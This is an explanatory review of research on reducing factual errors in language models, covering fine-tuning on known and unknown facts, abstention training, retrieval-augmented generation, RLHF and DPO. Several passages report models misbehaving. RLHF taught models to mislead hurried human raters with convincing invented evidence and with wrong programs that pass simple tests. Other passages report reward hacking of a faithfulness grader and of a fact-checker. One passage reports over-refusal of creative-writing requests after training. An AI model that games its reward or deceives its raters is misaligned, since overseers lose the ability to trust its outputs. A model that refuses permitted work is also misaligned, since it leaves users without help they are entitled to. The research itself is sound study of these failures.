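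After a single epoch of such training, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model lost 81% of its accuracy on the affected attribute and a 32-billion-weight one lost 74%, so greater scale did not prevent the loss. Some of this loss may reflect missing practice rather than damage, because the replaced examples would have taught the model to retrieve that attribute. The smaller losses on other attributes and on real-world facts are better evidence of damage. Dang and colleagues also found that a few unknown examples did much more harm when the training set contained no known examples of the same type of fact. The risk therefore depends on more than the overall share of unknown facts. None of these experiments included a frontier model, which would have stored far more of the facts in a typical training set.

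### Why a model loses facts it had

New facts might overwrite old ones, or they might leave them intact but disrupt how the model retrieves them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found evidence of overwriting in tiny models, with 44 million weights, trained from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were common overall. Progress then stalled while the attention layers, which pass information between words, learned to connect a person's name to the relevant fact. The models learned facts about individuals only after this stage, and at the same moment they began to make confident false predictions about people they had never seen.

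When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned these models on new people, knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network without attention layers behaved similarly, which suggests that the forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers, where transformers store many of their facts. Larger models seem to forget more slowly. PaLM 2-S performed best after roughly 240 to 480 updates, and at that point it still answered 96% of highly known questions correctly, even when trained only on unknown facts.

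Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can make a model fail to look up facts it has stored. Ghosal and colleagues proved, in a theoretical model, that training on little-known facts can teach a network to ignore the name in the question and give a generic answer, even when it has stored the right one. Dang and colleagues observed a similar effect in Qwen 2.5, where attention to the person's name fell as the share of unknown facts rose. Attention and accuracy largely recovered when they ended training with known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Shuffling the same examples through the training data helped less.

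However, attention to the name cannot be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This greatly reduced the errors on real-world questions, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further than without the penalty.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on how closely the new facts resemble the old. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had place-like names such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million place-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but random codes never lowered it by more than 4 points, however many the model learned. With 10,000 new facts, the drop grew steadily from 2 to 10 points as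 the names became more place-like. New facts therefore seem to interfere mainly with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way.

They take this as evidence against the argument that imitation teaches a model to answer without knowledge, since a model should learn that habit whatever the places are called. But a model could learn to make up answers about random codes without doing the same for real cities. More importantly, the model had originally answered all the test questions correctly, while the imitation argument is mostly about questions it could never answer. Interference explains how a model loses facts, but not why it guesses when it never knew the answer.

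If interference is the cause, developers may not have to remove unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for departing from the copy's output probabilities as it learned new facts. This cut the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones, so this method suits developers who only want to teach a format.

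Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, though there was less lost accuracy to recover. Standard fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. The frozen-copy method left it 1.7 points below the peak, without reducing the general quality of the answers.

### Teaching a model to decline

Training on unknown facts is useful if the example answers admit ignorance. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those answers are confident claims, the model will make confident claims too, but if they are "I don't know", it can learn to say that instead. This supports the imitation argument more directly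 than any fall in accuracy on known facts does.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown question in the half-and-half training set with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions at its best epoch and got 62% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Under a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, the change raises the total score if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. Long training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and the share it answered fell only to 56%.

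The model did lose some answers it could have given, and developers have to sort the facts again for each new model.

### From short answers to long ones

A short answer contains one fact, which is either known or unknown, but a typical training example for an assistant mixes many facts with advice and explanation, so developers have to sort it claim by claim. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers. For each factual claim in an example answer, GPT-5-mini wrote five questions, and the pre-trained model Qwen 3 4B answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got one that contradicted it. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the example without its unknown claims, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left.

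About 79% of the factual claims passed. Becker and colleagues compared this method, Recall Rewrite, with ordinary fine-tuning and with UNIT-cut, an earlier method that needs less computation and removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The table shows the results for 500 biographies, with the number of unsupported claims calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
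|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest precision, but UNIT-cut removed almost 3,000 unsupported claims while losing almost no supported ones. Going from UNIT-cut to Recall Rewrite removes about five unsupported claims for every three supported ones. Becker and colleagues also report a FActScore of 76.4 for Recall Rewrite, against 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but they count a refusal as a perfect answer, and refusals account for 50 of the 76 points. On a broader test of 500 real-world topics, with only 55 refusals, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, while the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter. It also improved precision on both tests for a second model, OLMo 3 7B.

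A further experiment varied only the share of known claims in the rewritten examples and kept 302 refusals in every training set. With no unknown claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 when half of the factual claims were unknown and 4 when all of them were. Examples of refusal had little effect when the other examples went beyond what the model knew, as expected from the imitation argument. Precision on biographies was 52% with no unknown claims, 40% with half unknown and 39% with all unknown. Almost all of the gain came from reducing the unknown share from half to zero, whereas the relationship for short answers was linear. The sets also differed somewhat in length, with 16.5 claims per answer in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown one.

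The model also sometimes became too cautious. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing that needed no particular facts. When asked about invented concepts, it declined 66% of the time instead of 44%, but questions with real answers made up a larger share of its refusals.

### Letting the user set the level

How cautious a model should be depends on its use, so one fixed level of caution will suit some users badly. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to follow a factuality level stated in the prompt. They made the training examples from biographies written by the model. They split each biography into facts and asked the model whether each fact was true. They then removed facts one by one, starting with those given the lowest probability of "True", until Wikipedia supported the target share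 of those left. Each biography yielded up to ten versions, for targets from 10% to 100%.

Without this training, stating a target in the prompt did not help. A 90% target was met by 3.8% of biographies, compared with 5.5% when the prompt stated no target. After training, 18.7% met a target of 80%, 12.6% met one of 90%, and 23.6% met one of 100%. The model had learned to respond to the stated target, and at a given level of precision it usually included slightly more facts than the untrained model. But the control is crude, because more than three-quarters of the answers missed each target, and a user who wants 90% precision would do better to ask for 100%.

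## Trials of retrieval: how it works and where it fails

Fine-tuning can train a model to leave out claims it is likely to get wrong, but adding new facts that way is slow and can make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned. Retrieval supplies facts when a user asks a question. It helps most with obscure subjects, but the model can still misuse the documents it is given.

### From question to answer

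Before anyone asks a question, developers split a collection of documents into passages. An encoder (a small neural network) turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. An index stores these vectors. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system fetches the passages whose vectors match it best. The language model then writes an answer with the question and the passages in its prompt. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question and so handles paraphrases badly.

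The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each question their system fetched the best few passages, typically five or ten, and a language model called BART worked out the probability of an answer with each passage separately. The system then combined the results:

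P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage), summed over the fetched passages

The first factor depends on how well the two vectors match. It is proportional to e raised to their dot product.

Suppose the system fetches two passages, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. BART gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 with the first passage and 0.9 with the second, so the total is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34. The second passage contributes 0.27 of this, or 79%, so training raises its probability of being fetched from 0.3 towards 0.79, without anyone having to label the useful passages. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) explains that the question encoder thus learns to favour passages that help produce the right answer.

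Lewis and colleagues updated only BART and the question encoder. They left the passage encoder and the index fixed, because changing that encoder would have meant encoding the passages again. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training the question encoder raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0% in development tests. The final system scored 44.5%, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a much larger model that answered without retrieval.

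Later systems mostly dropped the sum over passages. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a 2021 design that gives the model all the passages together, which is now the usual approach. The model can then combine facts from several passages, but it also receives all the irrelevant ones at once.

### Training a model to use what it finds

Ordinary training gives a model little practice with irrelevant search results. In an example from *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), Llama-2-13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, but got the answer wrong when given a passage about a different actor whose first name is Jason. Across five question sets, random passages lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average. Even the top Google result lowered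 accuracy on two sets, whose questions need common-sense reasoning, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger can deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, pairing each with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. With random passages, the tuned model did about as well as one fine-tuned and tested without retrieval. With the top Google result, it scored 45.7%, while an untuned model five times its size reached at most 42.4%. They also tried a method that doesn't require training the language model. A small second model checks whether the passage supports the answer, and if it doesn't, the system answers without the passage. This prevented bad passages from doing harm but also discarded useful ones.

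*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also taught a model when to search and how to grade its sources. Before each sentence, the model produces a special token indicating whether to search. If it searches, it writes a candidate sentence for each passage and rates the passage's relevance, its support for the sentence and the sentence's usefulness. The system keeps the candidates with the best combination of ratings and probability. For the training data, GPT-4 rated thousands of examples, a smaller model learned to imitate those ratings, and the smaller model then added ratings to 150,000 example answers. The main model learned from these answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

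The table compares versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Citation precision measures how well the cited passages support the model's claims.

| Version | PopQA (rare subjects) | TriviaQA | Biographies (FActScore) | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.7% | 30.5% | 44.5 | – |
| Retrieval only | 38.2% | 42.5% | 78.0 | 2.9% |
| Same examples without ratings, plus retrieval | 48.7% | 57.3% | 78.2 | 5.0% |
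| Self-RAG | 54.9% | 66.4% | 81.2 | 66.9% |

On biographies, the documents alone added 33.5 points and the special training only about 3 more. The training improved citations much more, but better citations did not mean more correct answers. In the test that measured citations, Self-RAG scored 30.0 for correctness, compared with 31.0 for the version trained without ratings. A related method, Corrective RAG, uses a separate evaluator to grade the documents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it searches the web if none of them is good enough.

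Supervised methods like these need many demonstrations of good searching, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) gives this as one reason researchers moved to reinforcement learning. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model only for its final answer, giving 1 point if it matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The model reasons in writing, issues a query and receives three passages from Wikipedia, and it can repeat these steps until it answers or reaches a limit. During training it learned to search more often.

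The updates apply only to text the model wrote itself. When Jin and colleagues also trained it on the retrieved passages, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

Across seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had an average accuracy of 18.1% from memory, 30.4% with a single search and 43.1% after Search-R1 training. The training questions came from two of the sets, but the gain over a single search was nearly as large on the other five, from 29.6% to 42.1%. Accuracy rose most on questions that require several facts. On one set of these, Bamboogle, it rose from 20.8% to 43.2%, compared with 58.5% to 63.8% on TriviaQA. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less, from 27.0% to at most 32.5% with the same algorithm.

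The single-search baseline had no training in using search, so any kind of practice might have produced some of this gain. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a simpler alternative called rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. It averaged 34.8%, so reinforcement learning does seem to add something. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained without demonstrations but used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and its two 7-billion-weight models averaged 42.2% and 43.8% in the same comparison. However, like other right-or-wrong grading, the Search-R1 reward still encourages a model to guess when its searches fail.

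### When the right passage is missing

Lewis and colleagues tested their system on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. An article that annotators had marked as evidence ranked first for 71% of the claims and was among the top ten for 90%. The model had to classify the other 10% without such an article. On Natural Questions, the system answered only 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

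Fetching more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but also adds distracting ones. *RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights did worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, when it received more than five passages. On another question set, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights scored 19.8% without retrieval and 15.6% with it.

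The proposed remedy is preference training on pairs of answers. For the better answer in each pair, the model is shown the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. It writes the worse answer from the same passages without seeing the correct one. Gemma's score on the second set rose from 15.6% to 59.0%, but on MuSiQue, a harder set, it rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%. The training and test questions for the second set came from the same collection, so the model may partly have learned what kind of answer counts as correct in that collection.

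### When the passage is wrong

A retrieved passage on the right subject can do more harm than an unrelated one. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Fang and colleagues found models were misled most by passages that seemed relevant but lacked the answer, or that contained false information. Yoran and colleagues examined questions that the model answered correctly from memory but got wrong when given a passage. The passage contained the model's wrong answer in 77% of cases when it was a low-ranked search result, compared with 37% when it was random.

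Out-of-date passages also cause errors. Lewis and colleagues tested their retrieval system on 82 positions, such as President of Peru, whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the right year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly, presumably because it often repeated the names of their predecessors. Such answers are false but faithful to the retrieved passages, so training a model to follow its documents more closely would not fix them.

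### When memory and passage disagree

Whether a model should trust its memory or a passage depends on how reliable each is. Let m be the chance that its memory is right and d the chance that the passage is right. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the odds that the passage is right and the memory wrong, rather than the reverse, are

d(1 − m) : m(1 − d)

For a well-known subject, the model's memory might be right 75% of the time and the retrieved passage 60%. If their errors are independent, then when the two disagree and one is right, memory is twice as likely to be the right one (0.30 to 0.15). For an obscure subject, where memory is right only 20% of the time, the passage is six times as likely to be right (0.48 to 0.08). A fixed rule for resolving conflicts will therefore do badly on one kind of subject or the other.

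In tests by Asai and colleagues, retrieval raised ChatGPT's accuracy on questions about rare subjects from 29.3% to 50.8%. On TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already answered most questions correctly, retrieval lowered its accuracy from 74.3% to 65.7%, and on a set of public-health claims from 70.1% to 54.7%. Unhelpful passages seem to have led it to replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

The opposite error is to ignore a good passage. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether models' reasoning after each search made proper use of the retrieved passages. The reasoning of Search-R1, one of the models, passed 69% of the time on Natural Questions and 56% on HotpotQA. The rest ignored the passages, contradicted them or made claims that the passages did not support.

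Accuracy scores can hide such faults. Another version of Search-R1, trained with an additional reward for following the required format, got 43.6% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 43.3% for the original, but only 24% of its reasoning passed, compared with 56% for the original.

However, this is weak evidence that the models relied more on memory than on the passages. Zhou and colleagues read the second version's output and found that it often searched again without writing anything about the passages it had just received. A model that Jin and colleagues trained in a similar way, but without search, got only 24% of HotpotQA questions right. The second version must therefore have used many of the passages, even if its written reasoning did not show it. A direct test would give a model passages that contradict facts it can recall without search, and count how often its answers follow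 the passages.

Unfaithful reasoning still matters to users who want to check how a model reached its answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small reward for reasoning that uses the passages properly. The share of faithful reasoning rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%, averaged over seven sets of questions. The faithfulness gain may be overstated, because the grader that provided the reward also measured the result. The accuracy gain does not depend on that grader, but it is small.

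The timing of the second reward also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues applied it from the start, faithfulness reached 77% but accuracy only 43.3%, which they regard as a form of reward hacking. They got a better result by rewarding only correct answers during the first pass through the data and then phasing in the second reward.

### When the answer goes beyond the documents

A model can also be given the right documents and still make claims they don't support. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B summarise hospital stays from patients' records. In summaries for 1,000 patients, GPT-4o judged that the records contradicted 11.2% of the claims and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 7.2%. About three-quarters of the summaries had at least one claim of either kind.

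Liu and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with direct preference optimisation. The model wrote eight summaries from each set of records, and a second model checked every claim. The researchers then paired a summary that had few flagged claims with one that had many, and required the two to have similar numbers of claims so that training would not simply reward saying less. The checker was unreliable on single claims, as only about 29% of its most confident reports of a contradiction were right. But the preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged claims and the rejected ones 4.8, so the pairs as a whole could still teach the model to make fewer errors.

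For 20 patients whose records were not used in training, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% as measured by the checker, and from 11.6% to 6.4% as measured by GPT-4o. The number of supported claims rose. Supervised fine-tuning on the better summaries alone reduced the share only to 10.0%, as measured by GPT-4o. Two researchers compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the trained model's summary more faithful 56 times and the original model's 18 times, with no clear preference in the other 26 comparisons.

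The gain was much smaller for the 1,000 patients, whose records came from a later dataset. Measured with GPT-4o, contradicted claims fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%, although unsettled claims fell from 7.2% to 4.8%. In the first test, the improvement was larger when measured with the checker, which also suggests that the model partly learned to get better scores from the checker. Preference training can make a model more faithful, but measuring the benefit with the system that supplied the training signal is likely to exaggerate it.

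### What retrieval costs

*RAGMark* (2026) measures each stage of retrieval on a machine with two A100 graphics processors. The table shows its results for Llama 3 8B. The energy figures are for the processor that ran the model.

| Set-up | Wait for first token | Time to write the rest | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64 ms | 84 ms | 30 J |
| Ten passages | 322 ms | 204 ms | 158 J |
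| Ten passages, reranked | 165 ms | 128 ms | 76 J |
| Ten passages, reranked and compressed | 108 ms | 111 ms | 53 J |

Encoding the question and searching the index took less than 35 ms. Most of the delay that retrieval adds comes from the language model having to process a longer prompt. Reranking uses a small model to keep only the best passages, and compression removes less useful words from them. Reranking took about 24 ms and compression about 58 ms, but these steps saved more time than they took. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with reference answers, stopped improving after about three passages, so fetching ten and giving the model all of them is mostly wasteful.

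Repeated searching is slower. Two rounds with ten passages each took about 1.5 seconds of model time, compared with 0.5 seconds for one round, partly because the model wrote a long intermediate answer in the first round. A model like Search-R1, which learns to search more often, therefore becomes more accurate but takes longer to answer.

Electricity adds little to the cost of answering a question. Even with ten passages, the two processors together used about 194 joules per question, or 0.05 kilowatt-hours per thousand questions. A developer who pays for a model by the token will mostly notice the cost of longer prompts. Ten passages of the average length in *RAGMark* add about 2,900 tokens, which would cost about 0.3 cents per question at an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens. A commercial search engine would add its own fees, and each further search raises both the token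 cost and the fees.

The index also needs memory and upkeep. Storing N passages as vectors of d numbers takes 2Nd bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so 9.2 million passages with d = 768 take about 14 GB. Search takes tens of milliseconds if the index fits in a graphics processor's memory, but can take orders of magnitude longer if it doesn't. Compressed and approximate indexes save space or time but sometimes miss the best passage. Adding a document only requires encoding that document, but switching to a new encoder means encoding the whole collection again. Someone has to remove documents that are wrong or out of date.

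Keeping the collection up to date does not help with questions it does not cover. Lewis and colleagues give the example of "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", which cannot be answered from Wikipedia. For such a question, the system has to search elsewhere, answer from memory or abstain.

Retrieval makes a system much easier to update. Lewis and colleagues got theirs to name the leaders of 2018 instead of those of 2016 by replacing the index, without further training.

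Retrieval also lets readers check an answer against its sources, but only if the citations are sound. Citation precision was 67% for Self-RAG and 65% for ChatGPT with retrieval. A cited source therefore may not support the claim, and a reader who needs to be sure still has to open the document.

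## Trials of preference training: human feedback and fact-checked pairs

Retrieval gives a model better source material, while preference training changes which of its possible answers it tends to give. If a model writes the same biography ten times, some versions will have far fewer errors than others. Preference training can make the more accurate versions more likely without teaching the model new facts. The result depends on who or what decides which version is better. Developers first relied on people, and later also on automatic fact-checkers.

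### Turning choices into a reward

In RLHF, the reward model that developers fit to people's choices is usually a language model altered to output a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

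Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), averaged over all the comparisons.

The language model then writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

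According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. It does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. In tests, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

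The gains in factuality were harder to interpret. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but this shows a gain in faithfulness to the text rather than in factual accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, both as "small but significant" and as a rough doubling in truthful and informative answers. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size. All these comparisons are with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so they don't separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of training on example answers.

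The contractors were also instructed to favour helpfulness in the training data when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, and to reverse that order only in the final evaluation. Training also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers call this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates.

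### What raters reward when they cannot check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the reward hacking that Schulman had warned about. They trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged 5,000 tokens, and to argue for its choice. They also trained a coding model of similar size to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, too little time for most people to read the whole passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct.

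| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Before RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs tended to pass the few tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become careless.

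When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the effect may differ in size for current models or for experts who take their time. But developers collect much of their preference data from people who spend even less time on each answer.

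Studies of larger collections of preferences find similar biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that preferred answers are disproportionately long and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length. It also cites a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what people prefer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that long and confident answers may win even when their information is no better, but does not measure this. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were longer and that preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria most important for safety.

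Reward models can add biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four and found that they favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. They favoured answers that agree with the user about as much as people did.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives one reason why unsure raters are poor judges. When a person and a model disagreed, the model persuaded the person 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. That ten-point difference came mostly from people who were already confident. Among those who began 90% sure of their answer, the model's success rate was about 17 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Among those who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. The analysis was exploratory, but it implies that a rater who doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up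 contributes almost no information about truth.

### From the reward to preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can pursue the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the model that would maximise the reward minus the penalty, which is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π\*, gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective.

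Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Write w for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the better answer and l for that of the worse one. The loss for a pair is then

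DPO loss = −log σ(β(w − l))

At the start of training, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so w and l are both 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, w is +2 and l is −1. The better answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the worse one about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)), or 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss has fallen to about 0.554. The pair's weight in the next update has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.426, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

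DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the better answer and −4 for the worse one give the same loss as 1 and −2, even though −1 means the better answer has become less probable than it was at the start. DPO can therefore lower its loss by making a false answer less likely without making the true one more likely.

The DPO formula also doesn't refer to truth, so DPO makes a model more factual only if the pairs are ranked on factual grounds. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with their summaries of hospital stays. They changed only how they formed the pairs, keeping the prompts, candidate summaries and training settings the same. With fact-checked pairs, GPT-4o judged that the records contradicted 7.4% of the trained models' claims. With randomly chosen pairs, the figure was 10.2%, not far below the untrained model's 11.6%. When they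 kept the fact-checker but no longer matched the summaries for number of claims or penalised repetition, the figure was 8.6% and repetition increased about fivefold.

### FactTune: ranking pairs with a fact-checker

Tian and colleagues were among the first to rank whole answers for DPO by factual accuracy. Their method, FactTune, has GPT-3.5 split each answer into atomic claims and then scores the claims in one of two ways. The Wikipedia version uses FActScore, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking as the judge. In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B replies to it 20 times. The claim's score is the fraction of replies that give the most common answer. The whole answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

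The confidence version needs no reference text, but as Tian and colleagues describe it, the score depends on how consistently the model replies, not on whether the replies match the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" all 20 times, the false claim gets the highest score. The method presumably works because models tend to make errors on subjects where their replies vary.

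The training data covered 296 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 150 medical conditions, with six questions each and six answers per question. Every two answers to the same prompt formed a preference pair unless their scores tied, which gives up to 13,320 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid for human checking, scoring the biographies by hand would have cost about $12,000. Tian and colleagues tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the average number of facts per answer for Llama-2-7B.

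| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat (Meta's RLHF model) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| FactTune, own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The Wikipedia version cut Llama-2-chat's error rate by 58% on biographies (from 25.2% of facts to 10.5%) and by 40% on medical questions (from 36.4% to 21.7%). Its biographies contained about two fewer correct facts and more than four fewer incorrect ones. The confidence version removed nearly as many errors from the biographies, but they had 41% fewer correct facts than Llama-2-chat's. On medical questions, both versions gave more correct facts than Llama-2-chat.

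Llama-2-chat is a general assistant, however, while the FactTune models had been trained on exactly these two kinds of prompt. Tian and colleagues also applied FactTune to Llama-2-chat itself, which is a better guide to what a developer would gain. The Wikipedia version cut the error rate by a third on biographies and by 13% on medical questions. The confidence version cut it by a quarter on biographies and hardly at all on medical questions. The tuned model kept almost all of its detail, and its biographies contained slightly more correct facts than those of the original Llama-2-chat.

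The Wikipedia version used much the same checker for training and testing, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to check some of the answers from the older Llama 1 model. These human checks found that the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The automatic checker had put the medical gain at 27 points instead of 18, so it overestimated the improvement somewhat, but most of the improvement was real.

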